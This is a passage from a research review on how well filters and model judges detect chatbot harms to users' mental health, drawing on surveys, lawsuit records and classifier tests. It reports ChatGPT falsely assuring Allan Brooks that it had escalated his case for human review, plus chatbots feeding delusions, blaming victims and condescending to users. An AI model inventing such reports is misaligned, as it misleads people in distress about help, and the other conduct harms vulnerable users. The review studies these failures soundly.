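All three collections give a distorted picture of how often harms occur. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that people who post on Reddit may differ from other users. Users are also more likely to post a conversation that shocks or amuses them than a dull one. In a popular challenge on the Replika forum, users gave the chatbot a virtual gun or knife to see what it would do, which presumably raised the count of antisocial acts. Other harms can be undercounted, because users may not post about a dependence that embarrasses them and can't post about one they haven't noticed.

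GPT-4o may have raised the figures further. The human coders found harmful behaviour in 454 of their 2,000 random excerpts, or 22.7%, compared with 29.3% for the whole collection. At the human rate, the total would be about 8,000 excerpts instead of 10,371. The screenshots also end in March 2023, so they come from much older models than people use now.

Chandra and colleagues surveyed only people who had already had a bad experience with a chatbot, so their results can't show how common such experiences are. Nguyen and colleagues relied on adult volunteers, who may have held back their most painful conversations. People most attached to a chatbot may also have been more willing to take part.

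*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) concludes that it is still unclear how often the harms occur and how they affect users. The review screened 3,137 articles and included 119, among them the work of Chandra and of Zhang. The 32 purely conceptual articles yielded 22 types of risk and harm. Privacy came up in 13 articles, false information and bias in 12 each, and emotional dependence and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, in nine each. These counts show what researchers worry about, which may differ from what happens to users.

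The empirical studies in the review leave the same gap. Of the 29 studies of chatbots as mental health support, 18 tested replies to prepared prompts or cases, which can identify a bad answer but can't show how it affects people. The only survey in that group suggested that regular users seldom encounter harmful content. Of the 36 articles on dependence, 19 measured chatbot use and mental health at a single point in time, so they can't show whether dependence makes people unwell or unwell people become dependent. Diel and colleagues cite one longitudinal study, by Huang and colleagues, which followed 3,843 adolescents and found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but not the reverse.

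The review itself has weaknesses. Diel and colleagues looked only for harms, included preprints and did not grade the studies' quality. Their agreement on which articles to include was moderate (kappa = 0.44).

None of the three taxonomies has a separate category for help that comes too late, and Diel and colleagues do not describe it as a separate risk. This is only weak evidence that late help is rare, because it is harder to document than an insult. A user can't take a screenshot of a crisis line number that didn't appear, and someone in distress may not know that it should have appeared five turns earlier.

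### What a message filter could catch

*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, an article on how to assess chatbots' safety for mental health, lists compulsive use, disrupted sleep and withdrawal from people among the harms that can occur without overtly unsafe text. A filter might still catch a sign of these harms if the user mentions one. Nguyen and colleagues had some success automatically detecting most of their 14 behaviours, but detecting a behaviour does not show that it harmed the user.

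The table combines the categories from the three taxonomies and adds late help. Its entries follow from the definitions and from what each kind of filter receives, and are not test results.

| Category | Filter that reads one message | Filter that reads a prompt and its reply | What it would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insults, threats and hate | Yes | Yes | Little, if the language is open |
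| Encouragement of self-harm or drug use | Yes, if explicit | Yes, including a cheerful answer to a stated plan | Earlier turns, if the user mentioned the plan before |
| Sexual advances after a refusal | Only by banning all sexual text | Yes, if the refusal is in the prompt | Earlier refusals |
| False information | Seldom | Seldom | A reliable source of facts |
| Condescension or relentless cheerfulness | Blatant cases | Some subtler cases | Training examples with labels for tone |
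| Disregard of distress | No | Possibly, with a question about neglected distress | A standard for a good reply |
| Refusal that leaves the user without help | The refusal, but not its effect | The refusal and the request | Knowledge of what the user needed |
| Control and manipulation by the chatbot | Blatant cases | Blatant cases | Repetition across turns and sessions |
| Emotional dependence and deference | Only if the user expresses it openly | Only if the user expresses it openly | Frequency over time, and the user's other sources of support |
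| Compulsive use and withdrawal from people | Only if the user mentions it | Only if the user mentions it | Times of use, and information about life outside the chat |
| Sadness, lost confidence and other effects | Only what the user writes | Only what the user writes | The user's own account, and a comparison with life without the chatbot |
| Help that comes too late | No | No | The whole conversation and a deadline |

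## Case records: what filters flagged in conversations that ended badly

If a conversation ends badly and the filter gave no message a high score, the company needs a better detector. If many messages scored highly but nobody acted, the company needs rules about who must act on an alarm. If the chatbot responded to the danger, but too late or in a way that was little use to the person, the company needs a better response. The outcome alone doesn't show which of these was missing.

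Four people's conversations have left enough of a record to examine what filters flagged. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, and Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American policy analyst, died by suicide. Allan Brooks, a Canadian who runs a small business, spent weeks in a delusion and recovered. Much of what the public knows about Setzer and Raine comes from their parents' lawsuits, and no court has established whether those allegations are true. The records for Brooks and Rottenberg carry more weight because outsiders have read their full transcripts.

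### "Come home"

Setzer had a long romantic role-play with a Character.AI chatbot that played Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. Park, Afroogh and colleagues (2025) quote one exchange in *Do You Feel Comfortable?*. Setzer asked, "What if I told you I could come home right now?" and the chatbot answered, "please do, my sweet king". They take "come home" to imply suicide, because he had expressed a wish to leave this world and be with the character. The chatbot used no hate speech and gave no direct instructions for self-harm, so they conclude that standard filters had nothing to flag. They base this on reading the exchange, not on running a filter on it.

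That judgement is plausible. Couples send each other such messages when one of them is working late. The text is odd only in that nobody can come home to a fictional queen, but people who role-play on Character.AI write such things as part of the story, so a filter that flagged them all would mostly flag fiction. As with the heart tablets in the invented conversation, the danger showed only in earlier turns, where he had connected being with the character to leaving the world.

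Even with those turns, the exchange would have been harder for a detector to interpret that evening than it is for readers today, who know what happened next. It had at least two possible meanings, one of them harmless. But the chatbot could have dropped the role and asked him what he meant.

Adding the phrase to a list of warning signs would not help much, although it has come up again. Michael Lines sued OpenAI in July 2026, alleging that weeks of exchanges with ChatGPT led him to attempt suicide so that he could "come home" to Jesus, who he believed was the chatbot (Ars Technica, *Man told ChatGPT he was feeling delusional. ChatGPT insisted he was Jesus*, 2026). He had given ChatGPT a much plainer warning by saying he worried he was delusional, but according to the logs it continued the exchanges.

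Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI in October 2024. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that the judge let most of the claims proceed and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle, so the case ended without a finding on whether the chatbot contributed to Setzer's death. The court dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalise the agreement or ask to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that the agreement also covered Google and Character.AI's two founders, and that the defendants settled four other cases.

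### Brooks: a signal outside the safety process

In May 2025 ChatGPT persuaded Brooks that he had discovered a mathematical formula with limitless potential and that the fate of the world depended on what he did next. The conversation ran to more than a million words over about 300 hours. Nolan (2025) reports in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation shows how quickly* that Brooks had no history of mental illness and broke free of these beliefs after about three weeks, with help from Google's chatbot Gemini.

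A filter with the usual categories would have found little in this conversation, because enthusiasm about a formula is not forbidden content. Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, analysed the transcripts with Brooks's permission in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025). He applied OpenAI's own safety classifiers to ChatGPT's messages, and they flagged those messages repeatedly. The classifiers could detect, among other things, over-validation, which means affirming what a user says or feels far more than it deserves. Adler told Nolan that this signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop".

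The diagnosis here differs from the one in Setzer's case. Software that OpenAI already had could detect a harm of tone and pattern that involved no forbidden content. But Adler ran the classifiers months afterwards, so his analysis shows what OpenAI could have detected in May 2025, not that anyone received a warning and ignored it.

Brooks's transcripts also can't show how useful the alarm would have been, because they cover a single conversation already known to have gone wrong. They don't show how often the same classifiers flag harmless conversations. If ChatGPT flattered most of its users that spring, a rule that stopped every over-validating reply would have interrupted many harmless conversations, such as requests for recipes. A long run of flags on praise for increasingly strange ideas would have been a better reason to look at the conversation than any single flag.

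When Brooks realised what had happened, he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know. ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI". When Brooks questioned this, ChatGPT assured him that his distress had set off an automatic flag and that ChatGPT had also triggered one manually. A few hours later it described the conversation as a high-severity incident awaiting human review.

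None of this had any basis. ChatGPT cannot start a human review and cannot see whether OpenAI's systems have flagged a conversation, as OpenAI confirmed to Adler by email. Unlike most claims in the lawsuits, this one rests on a transcript and the company's own statement. A message filter would probably pass the false assurance, because it looks like a responsible reply to someone in distress. But it could harm that person, because someone who believes help is coming has a reason to stop looking for it.

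Brooks wrote to OpenAI's support team, reporting a severe psychological impact and offering the full transcripts. After some automated messages, he got a personal reply explaining how to change the name ChatGPT used for him and what it stored about him. He wrote back that this was a serious report of psychological harm and asked for the safety or legal team. The next reply was a general one about chatbots' mistakes, and a third attempt, with files of excerpts, was no more successful. Detection was no longer the problem, because Brooks had described the harm directly to OpenAI. As far as he could tell, his report still did not reach anyone who could act on it.

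An OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT. The spokesperson added that the company had since improved ChatGPT's responses to people in distress, partly by encouraging breaks during long sessions.

### Raine: flags that stopped nothing

Adam Raine began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died on April 11, 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. The *First Amended Complaint*, by their lawyers at Edelson PC, alleges that the chatbot became his closest confidant while OpenAI's moderation software scored every message and image he sent. The figures below are also allegations.

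| What the complaint alleges | Figure |
|---|---|
| Messages flagged for self-harm | 377 |
| Of these, with confidence above 50% | 181 |
| Of these, with confidence above 90% | 23 |
| Flagged messages per week, December 2024 | 2 to 3 |
| Flagged messages per week, April 2025 | More than 20 |
| Self-harm score of the last photograph he sent | 0% |
| Conversations that OpenAI's systems stopped | None |

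If these figures are right, the filter worked for much of the text. A 50% threshold would have discarded 196 of the 377 flags, and a 90% threshold would have left only 23. But 23 near-certain flags on one teenager's account justify a closer look.

A weekly count of flags would have shown a rise of at least sixfold in four months, which no single score could show. Part of that rise may reflect Raine's heavier use of ChatGPT, which grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to over 300 in April, but it would have been worth acting on either way. Edelson PC puts the traffic at more than 650 messages a day at its height. A week at that rate comes to about 4,550 messages, and 20 flagged messages would be less than half of one per cent of them. A reviewer who drew a message at random would almost always have drawn a harmless one, and the week's average score would have looked reassuring.

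The same record also shows a failure of detection. The software scored the last photograph 0% for self-harm, although the complaint argues that months of earlier messages made its meaning clear. A better procedure for acting on flags would not have caught this photograph, and the flags from the winter would still have gone unanswered even if the image classifier had been better.

It is unclear when the scores were produced. Edelson PC says they came from real-time monitoring. But the complaint attributes the photograph's score to OpenAI's Moderation API, which outside developers use to score content and which anyone with the messages can run later. If the lawyers did so, the scores, like Adler's, would show what could be detected. Only OpenAI's internal logs could show what its systems registered at the time and whether any employee saw it.

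The complaint's central claim is that OpenAI could stop conversations but chose not to when users discussed self-harm. The lawyers point out that ChatGPT already refused requests for copyrighted text, and they cite a May 2024 instruction that the chatbot should not "change or quit the conversation" when a user discusses suicide. On that account, the software was working as designed when it let the conversations continue.

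The instruction is easier to defend than it appears in the complaint. Someone who confides a suicidal thought and is refused may be left alone with it, and may not confide again. But OpenAI could have used the flags without ending the conversation, either to have a person review the account or to limit what the chatbot would discuss while keeping it available to talk.

Edelson PC also uses OpenAI's publications against it. OpenAI's report on a later model, GPT-5, shows that GPT-4o, which Raine used, handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly 100% of the time in single-prompt tests, but 73.5% of the time in conversations with several turns. The two tests may have differed in other ways, and they measured the chatbot's replies, not the filter. The results fit what OpenAI wrote on the day the parents sued, that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions".

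OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. In its November 2025 answer, the company said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also relied on his statements to ChatGPT that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it.

The case is now part of a larger proceeding. Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) lists Raine's and Brooks's suits with others against OpenAI, and the San Francisco court will handle the steps before trial (Tech Justice Law, *Case Update*). In August 2026 Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The proceeding was still growing in October. *Another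 Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes four new private suits that the plaintiffs' lawyers expect to join it, and separate suits by eight state attorneys general. These steps are procedural and don't settle whose account of Raine's conversations is correct.

OpenAI has since introduced alerts to parents in ChatGPT for Teens, launched in August 2026. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, describes tests on accounts linked to a parent. One tester posed as a 13-year-old and talked about self-harm for 15 minutes, and others continued for up to an hour, but no alert arrived. People outside the company cannot tell whether the software failed to detect the danger or detected it but the conversation did not meet the rule for sending an alert.

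### Help that came but did not suit the situation

OpenAI's figure of 100 referrals contradicts the complaint less than it seems to. Edelson PC concedes that ChatGPT sometimes offered crisis resources and gently suggested that Raine reach out to someone. The complaint's objection is that the chatbot then carried on with the conversation. One day in March, after he described a difficult talk with his mother, it allegedly told him that it was "honestly wise" not to open up to her for now. A reviewer who counted referrals would credit the chatbot with all 100 and might miss the reply that steered him away from his mother.

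A high count of referrals can also be a bad sign. Once a chatbot has referred the same boy to help dozens of times, the earlier referrals have evidently not been enough, and repeating the same sentence is unlikely to be the right response.

Chatbots sometimes give the right response late. Nolan recounts press reports about Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old with several psychiatric diagnoses who came to believe that OpenAI had killed a conscious being inside its software. On April 25, 2025, he told ChatGPT that he intended to provoke the police into shooting him. ChatGPT appeared to encourage his anger at first, and only later tried to calm him and urged him to get help. Police shot and killed him that day. The reports support this order of replies, but they don't show that an earlier warning would have saved him.

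Rottenberg's conversations are the hardest case for anyone writing a standard for good replies. She had left her job in Washington in 2024 and was looking for another when her sleep and mood got worse. For months she confided in a version of ChatGPT that acted as a therapist named Harry. She did not tell her parents or her best friend how bad things were, and her human therapist did not know she was suicidal. She died in February 2025. Her friend found the conversations months later, and Rottenberg's mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, gave NPR the nearly 1,800-page log.

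NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that ChatGPT recommended 988, the American crisis line, to Rottenberg. It is unclear whether she called. Her conversations would have counted as a success on a checklist based on whether the chatbot had mentioned human help.

Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a person who intends to die by suicide needs to be connected to a human who is trained to assess the risk and can get them to care. She said chatbots don't make that connection. OpenAI's spokesperson said that what ChatGPT does now includes "connecting them with local crisis resources such as 988", but that describes a referral, while Wilcox means a handover. A referral leaves the next step to someone who may be too exhausted or ashamed to take it. Better wording could make that step a little easier, but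 ChatGPT couldn't take it for Rottenberg by, for example, bringing a trained person into the conversation.

Reiley believes that the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people. The log can't show whether the daughter would otherwise have told her therapist or no one at all. Vaile Wright, a psychologist at the American Psychological Association, told NPR that people turn to chatbots partly because they feel they are a burden to others and because the software doesn't judge them. If a chatbot passed every disclosure on to a relative or a crisis team, some people would get help in time, but others would stop disclosing. The four cases don't show how many people would be in either group.

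### Frequency and cause

A single transcript can prove that something is possible. Brooks's transcripts show that ChatGPT could invent a safety report and defend the invention when he questioned it. Cases can also reveal a mechanism that a test of the classifier alone would miss, such as a failure to act on the classifier's output.

These case records can't show how common these harms are. Nolan reports that by October 2025 researchers had counted at least 17 reported cases of people who fell into delusions during long chatbot conversations, three of them involving ChatGPT. Like the Reddit screenshots, that number depends on who came forward, and calculating a rate would require knowing how many people had similar conversations and came to no harm.

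Causation is even harder to establish. Raine's use of ChatGPT and his distress increased together, and either could have driven the other. His earlier suicidal thoughts don't clear OpenAI, since a chatbot can harm someone already at risk. The evidence that ChatGPT had an effect is stronger in Brooks's case, because he had no earlier illness, the content of his delusion took shape in the conversation, and another chatbot helped to end it. But this is an inference about one man, and nobody can observe what would have happened to him that May without ChatGPT.

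Because these cases come from lawsuits, they also leave out any conversation in which a filter flagged a teenager's messages 377 times and the teenager got better. Such conversations stay in company logs. Without them, nobody can calculate what share of accounts with Raine's pattern of flags belong to people in real danger, or how many other families an alarm set to catch him would have alerted by mistake.

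## Classifier tests: can software recognise belittling and misplaced sympathy?

Unlike case records, classifier tests can show how often a detector raises false alarms, if researchers test it on harmless examples as well as harmful ones and compare its labels with human judgements. The simplest tests cover tone in a short exchange, such as a reply that talks down to someone or sympathises with the wrong thing.

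### Insults and condescension in online comments

Researchers first studied the effect of context on comments that people write to each other. In *Toxicity Detection*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) gave 250 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages to two groups of crowd workers. One group saw only the comment, and the other also saw the previous comment and the title of the discussion. The groups disagreed on 13 comments (5.2%). The group with context judged nine of these toxic and four harmless. For example, "Great argument!" looks like praise unless the reader can see that it answers an insult.

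The team then trained classifiers on a larger set and found no evidence that context improved them. A follow-up paper, *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021), suggests that context helps with too few comments to improve the overall average. The researchers had 10,000 comments labelled with and without context, and the label again changed for about 5%. When they also gave the toxicity filter Perspective the previous comment, its errors shrank only on comments where context had clearly changed people's judgement.

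Condescension should depend more on context, because the words are often friendly. Wang and Potts (2019) point out in *TalkDown* that a remark that is acceptable between friends may be condescending when a customer says it to a shop clerk. They collected Reddit replies that quoted an earlier comment and seemed to call it condescending, and crowd workers checked whether each reply did. The workers' agreement was 0.593 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters.

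Wang and Potts measured their classifier with F1, which combines precision *P* and sensitivity *S*:

F1 = 2*PS* / (*P* + *S*).

An F1 score is high only if precision and recall are both high. In a test with 20 ordinary remarks for every condescending one, the classifier's F1, averaged over the two classes, was 0.650 when it read only the quoted words and 0.684 when it also read the text before them. Random guessing scored 0.371. Context helped a little, but most of the improvement over guessing came from the quoted words alone. The labels may exaggerate how much those words reveal, since they mostly capture condescension obvious enough for someone to complain about.

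### Pity and stigma

Condescension was still hard to detect in newer work. Xiang, Wang and Cortés Lemos (2026), in *Patronizing and Condescending Language Detection in English and Mandarin*, tested classifiers on news passages about vulnerable groups. One condescending passage suggests that better-off families "adopt poor families" to help them out of poverty. The best classifier had a precision of 0.565 and a sensitivity of 0.495. It found about 52 of the 105 condescending passages and wrongly flagged about 40 of the other 941. An earlier version labelled every passage harmless, so it was right 90% of the time but found none of the condescending ones.

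Stigma towards people with mental illness can take the form of pity, so it overlaps with condescension. Baes, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication*, labelled 470 news and Reddit texts, 87 of them as stigmatising, and then gave the texts to four language models. With the shortest instructions, GPT-5.5 identified 86% of the stigmatising texts, but only 28% of the texts it flagged had been labelled stigmatising. The best F1 score of any model was 0.506.

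The models tended to flag text about grim subjects even when its attitude wasn't hostile. For instance, they flagged a question about whether cannabis could lead to schizophrenia, but often missed subtler cases, such as the dismissal of ADHD as "an excuse". Stricter rules reduced false alarms but increased misses. With only a definition of stigma, Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised 102 false alarms and missed 40 cases. When it also had examples and the human annotators' rules, it raised 47 false alarms and missed 56 cases.

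An ordinary toxicity filter would be little help here. Its scores had a correlation of 0.06 with the stigma labels, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Baes and colleagues also found that a detector can perform very poorly on a new kind of text. They trained a model on interviews in which people answered a chatbot's questions about someone with depression. The model's F1 score was 0.911 on other interviews of this kind, but 0.266 on the news and Reddit texts. A detector that works on Reddit may fail just as badly on chatbots' replies.

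### Blame and belittling in chatbots' replies

Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks* describes a study in which the paediatrician Ryan Brewster and his colleagues posed as teenagers in trouble. When they posed as a teenager who had been sexually assaulted, one chatbot replied, "I fear your actions may have attracted unwanted attention." The reply blames the victim without any insult or threat.

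A chatbot's tone may also depend on the user's apparent background. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) reports a test in which models answered users with different backgrounds. When the researchers read the refusals, they found condescending or mocking language in 43.74% of Claude's responses to less educated users, compared with less than 1% for highly educated ones. Some replies imitated broken English. The models are now old, but the result supports Ibrahim and colleagues' criticism of tests that assume one universal user.

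Researchers now often use a model judge, a language model that grades replies against a written standard. *MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to grade simulated counselling for harms such as blaming, invalidation and gaslighting (making clients doubt their own perceptions). Two experts then independently judged 100 samples. The model judge agreed with the first expert on 86.8% and with the second on 80%, but the kappas, which correct for chance agreement, were only 0.33 and 0.39.

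This is because most of the samples were harmful. The published percentages imply that the first expert called 82 of 91 samples harmful, so a judge that always answered "harmful" would have agreed with that expert 90% of the time. GPT-4o-mini labelled as harmless only four of the nine samples that the first expert considered harmless, and nine of the 23 that the second did. It caught over 90% of the samples that either expert considered harmful, but it would also flag a lot of acceptable counselling.

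A second judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, gave the same verdict as the first on only 41% to 62% of replies, depending on which chatbot had written them.

Some cases are hard for people too. In one, a client has been staying out late and skipping classes, and the counsellor asks whether an aspiring lawyer should behave like that. The experts did not at first recognise this as blame. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found a similar difficulty with replies to teenagers' mental-health questions. A model judge matched an expert on 77% of 30 replies, and the two disagreed mainly where the expert inferred a meaning beyond the explicit wording.

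Warmth is especially hard for model judges to grade. In *aipsy-judge*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) had three models grade 3,000 chatbot messages on six qualities, under instructions that limited the score for performative validation. The judges agreed least on empathy, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.24, compared with 0.80 on whether a message called for a crisis flag. The Gemini judge also gave replies from its own model family an average of 4.14 out of 5, while the other two judges gave the same replies 3.16. Keeman and Keeman's company makes a competing judge, and their only human reference was the company's psychologist, but the disagreement between the three models doesn't depend on the psychologist's ratings.

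### Sympathy with the wrong thing

Suppose a user writes, "My sister forgot my birthday because she has never cared about me." A chatbot could say that this must hurt, ask whether the sister might have had a bad week, or agree that the sister doesn't care. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) calls these responses soothing, reframing and endorsing. Endorsing can be misplaced sympathy, because the chatbot has heard only one side.

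In one study, GPT-5.6 replied to 2,991 Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice. It answered each post once with no assigned role, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Both roles made the replies more soothing, but compared with having no role, the model endorsed users' views more often as a friend and less often as a therapist. A detector that measured only warmth would therefore miss the main difference between the two roles.

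Two clinically trained raters checked 60 replies. Their agreement, measured by a kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.80 for soothing and 0.69 for reframing, but only 0.40 for endorsing. With so few replies, the last figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.64. Chi and colleagues also compared two model judges with the average of the two raters, and the models scored 0.63 and 0.65 for endorsing. Averaging smooths out each rater's quirks, so these scores don't show that the models are better than the raters, but they are still one of the more encouraging results for software.

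Lay raters did worse. The majority of them noticed 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement (60%) that both experts had marked. They also rated the friend and the therapist about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4. A company that relied on users' ratings would be unlikely to spot the difference between the two.

A judge model can detect that a chatbot took the user's side, but it usually can't determine whether the user deserved that support. Someone whose employer has cheated them, for example, may need to hear that they are right to be angry.

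### How GAUGE scores a reply

Park and colleagues, who discuss Setzer's conversation, propose a different kind of detector called GAUGE. It uses the probabilities that the chatbot's own model assigns to emotion words while producing a reply, including words that never appear in the reply, instead of judging the finished text.

1. **Read the probabilities.** At each step *k* of the reply, GAUGE takes the logarithm of the probability of every word on a list drawn from the NRC Emotion Lexicon. If a word consists of several tokens, it adds their logarithms. The results form a list of numbers, the vector **r**ₖ.
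2. **Average them.** For a reply with *T* steps, the average is **z** = (**r**₁ + … + **r**_T) / *T*.
3. **Learn a harmful direction.** GAUGE goes through training dialogues labelled harmful (*S* = +1) or safe (*S* = −1) and updates a vector **λ** after each one: **λ** ← (1 − β)**λ** + α*S***z**/|**z**|. Harmful dialogues pull **λ** towards them and safe ones push it away. The constants α and β set how fast it learns and forgets. After training, **λ** stays fixed.
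4. **Score a new reply.** The score is the cosine similarity between the learned direction and the reply's average, **λ**·**z** / (|**λ**||**z**|). It is positive if the reply leans towards the harmful direction.

This invented example uses only two words, "hopeless" and "proud". A harmful training reply has the average (−6, −9), so "hopeless" was the more likely word, and a safe one has (−9, −6). If both count equally, **λ** points in the direction (1, −1), towards "hopeless" and away from "proud". A new reply with (−7, −8) scores about 0.07, and one with (−8, −7) about −0.07.

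Park and colleagues tested GAUGE on DiaSafety, a collection of human-chatbot dialogues in which the harm mostly depends on context. They report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful dialogue scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.588 and GAUGE scored 0.670.

That is an improvement, but GAUGE still ranks about one pair in three the wrong way round. It also had an advantage because it learned its direction from DiaSafety's own training dialogues. Its AUROC of 0.670 comes from the best of four ways of combining its scores, and the worst reached 0.627. Its F1 of 0.642 is only slightly above the 0.628 of HateBERT, an older filter whose AUROC of 0.508 is close to chance. Because DiaSafety mixes several harms, such as ignoring a risk or agreeing with a toxic remark, the result doesn't show how well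 GAUGE recognises belittling.

The method may also penalise good replies. Park and colleagues acknowledge that "I understand why you feel hopeless" could score as harmful because of its negative words, although a therapist might say it. When the chatbot told Lena not to make a drama of it, the reply might have looked safer because it turned away from her feelings.

GAUGE missed 18 of the 299 requests in MinorBench, a set of requests that a chatbot should refuse when a child makes them, while Llama Guard 3 missed 291. GAUGE's low miss rate means little without a false-alarm rate on children's harmless requests, because a program that flagged every message would have missed none of the 299.

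### What filters flag in therapy

Therapy conversations are a good test for false alarms, because people in therapy have good reasons to talk about anger, sex, violence and suicide. In *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran three filters on transcripts of 258 counselling sessions between people. Earlier researchers had rated 154 of the sessions as high quality and 104 as low quality.

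| Filter | Sensitivity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's omni-moderation | 0.09 | 0.53 |
| Google's ShieldGemma | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| Meta's Llama Guard 3 | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| Mistral model that the researchers trained on counselling data | 0.51 | 0.58 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so random flagging would score 0.5. Llama Guard 3 caught more than the other two ready-made filters mainly because it flagged more material overall. It marked 28% of the material as unsafe. About 90% of those flags were for "Specialized Advice", which covers medical, legal and financial advice, so it was largely flagging counsellors for giving advice.

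The filters also flagged harmless disclosures. In one flagged conversation, a client tells the therapist that she was angry and pushed her "idiot sister" out of the way. The therapist had asked about her anger, so the disclosure was an appropriate part of the session. The filters don't show which words triggered the flag, so another passage may have been responsible.

The sensitivity figures are less certain than they appear in the table. Kim and colleagues describe the human labels in one place as marking sensitive content and in another as marking toxic or inappropriate replies by the therapist. A client's account of self-harm would fit only the first description, so whether a filter that passes it has made a mistake depends on which definition applies.

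### Whether people agree

A detector can't agree with people more closely than they agree with each other, unless it learns from some average of their judgements. The coefficients below correct for chance in different ways, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Study | Raters | Question | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Potts | Crowd workers | Does the reply call the quoted passage condescending? | 0.59 |
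| Baes and colleagues | Four stigma specialists | Does the text express stigma? | 0.40 |
| Chi and colleagues | Two clinically trained raters | How far does the reply endorse the user's view? | 0.40 |
| Chi and colleagues | Lay raters | The same | 0.08 |

The highest figure comes from the crowd workers, who had the easiest task because they could read someone's complaint. Without a complaint to read, even specialists often disagreed. Two clinical experts agreed more closely in Sankar, Nafar and colleagues (2026), *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma*, reaching a weighted kappa of 0.75 on how severe the stigma in models' reasoning was. But that figure covers only 49 of 100 examples, because the team removed those with little or no stigma, so it mostly doesn't measure agreement on whether stigma was present at all.

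None of these studies compares how people from different cultures judge the same reply. Chi and colleagues' lay raters all lived in the United States, and Baes and colleagues note that their labels don't directly include the views of people with mental illness. Xiang and colleagues plan to adapt their detector to Mandarin, but the Mandarin text comes from social media and the English text from news. A difference in scores could therefore reflect the kind of text as easily as the culture.

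There is reason to expect differences between cultures. In another study that Science News describes, psychologists found a chatbot ignoring signals about a client's cultural values. Users within one culture differ too, since an explanation that reassures a beginner may insult a nurse. Developers could at least keep such disagreement visible. Xenos and colleagues, for example, recorded the share of raters who found each comment toxic, which keeps minority objections that a majority vote would discard. If the objections came mostly from one group of users, the developer could look into why.

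### What a transcript loses from a voice

A transcript of a spoken reply keeps the words but loses pitch, pace, loudness, emphasis, pauses and sighs. "Take your time" can be patient or contemptuous, depending on the delivery. A filter that reads only the transcript must give both versions the same score because the words are identical. The transcript also loses information about the user, who may be crying while saying that everything is fine.

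*Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) includes tone among its tests of audio models. A model judge gives each answer one label, such as supportive, neutral, patronising or dismissive. However, the definitions of "patronising" and "dismissive" concern what the answer says and how much effort it shows, not how it sounds. One example of a patronising answer begins, "This is very easy, you just need to...". A judge that followed these definitions could catch condescending words in a spoken answer but might miss kind words spoken with contempt.

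No one seems to have published a measurement of how well a detector recognises belittling in a chatbot's voice. A direct test would use two recordings of the same sentence, one warm and one contemptuous. Listeners would first confirm that they hear the difference, and the detector would then have to tell the recordings apart by tone alone.

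## Classifier tests: do detectors that read the whole conversation catch risk, and in time?

A risk to the user often emerges over several messages, but some new filters still read one message at a time. ROOST's *Mila’s Suicide Prevention Guardrail* announces a free classifier, built with the Canadian AI institute Mila, that checks whether a chatbot's reply encourages suicide or helps with it. Its F1 score was 0.99 on 1,200 synthetic examples, and it caught about 89% of the harmful replies in a smaller, handwritten set of indirect and coded cases. It reads only the chatbot's reply, and a version that handles several turns is still being planned.

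Other developers have built conversation-level detectors. A useful detector must flag conversations that become dangerous, do so early enough to change what the chatbot says next, and not flag the rest.

### Reading each message with its history

MindGuard, the detector from Farinhas and colleagues, reads a user's message together with everything before it and classifies the message as safe, self-harm risk, or risk of harm to others. "Safe" is meant clinically and includes depression without suicidal thoughts, past trauma, and figures of speech such as "drowning in work". A past suicide attempt counts as a risk if the user links it to present thoughts.

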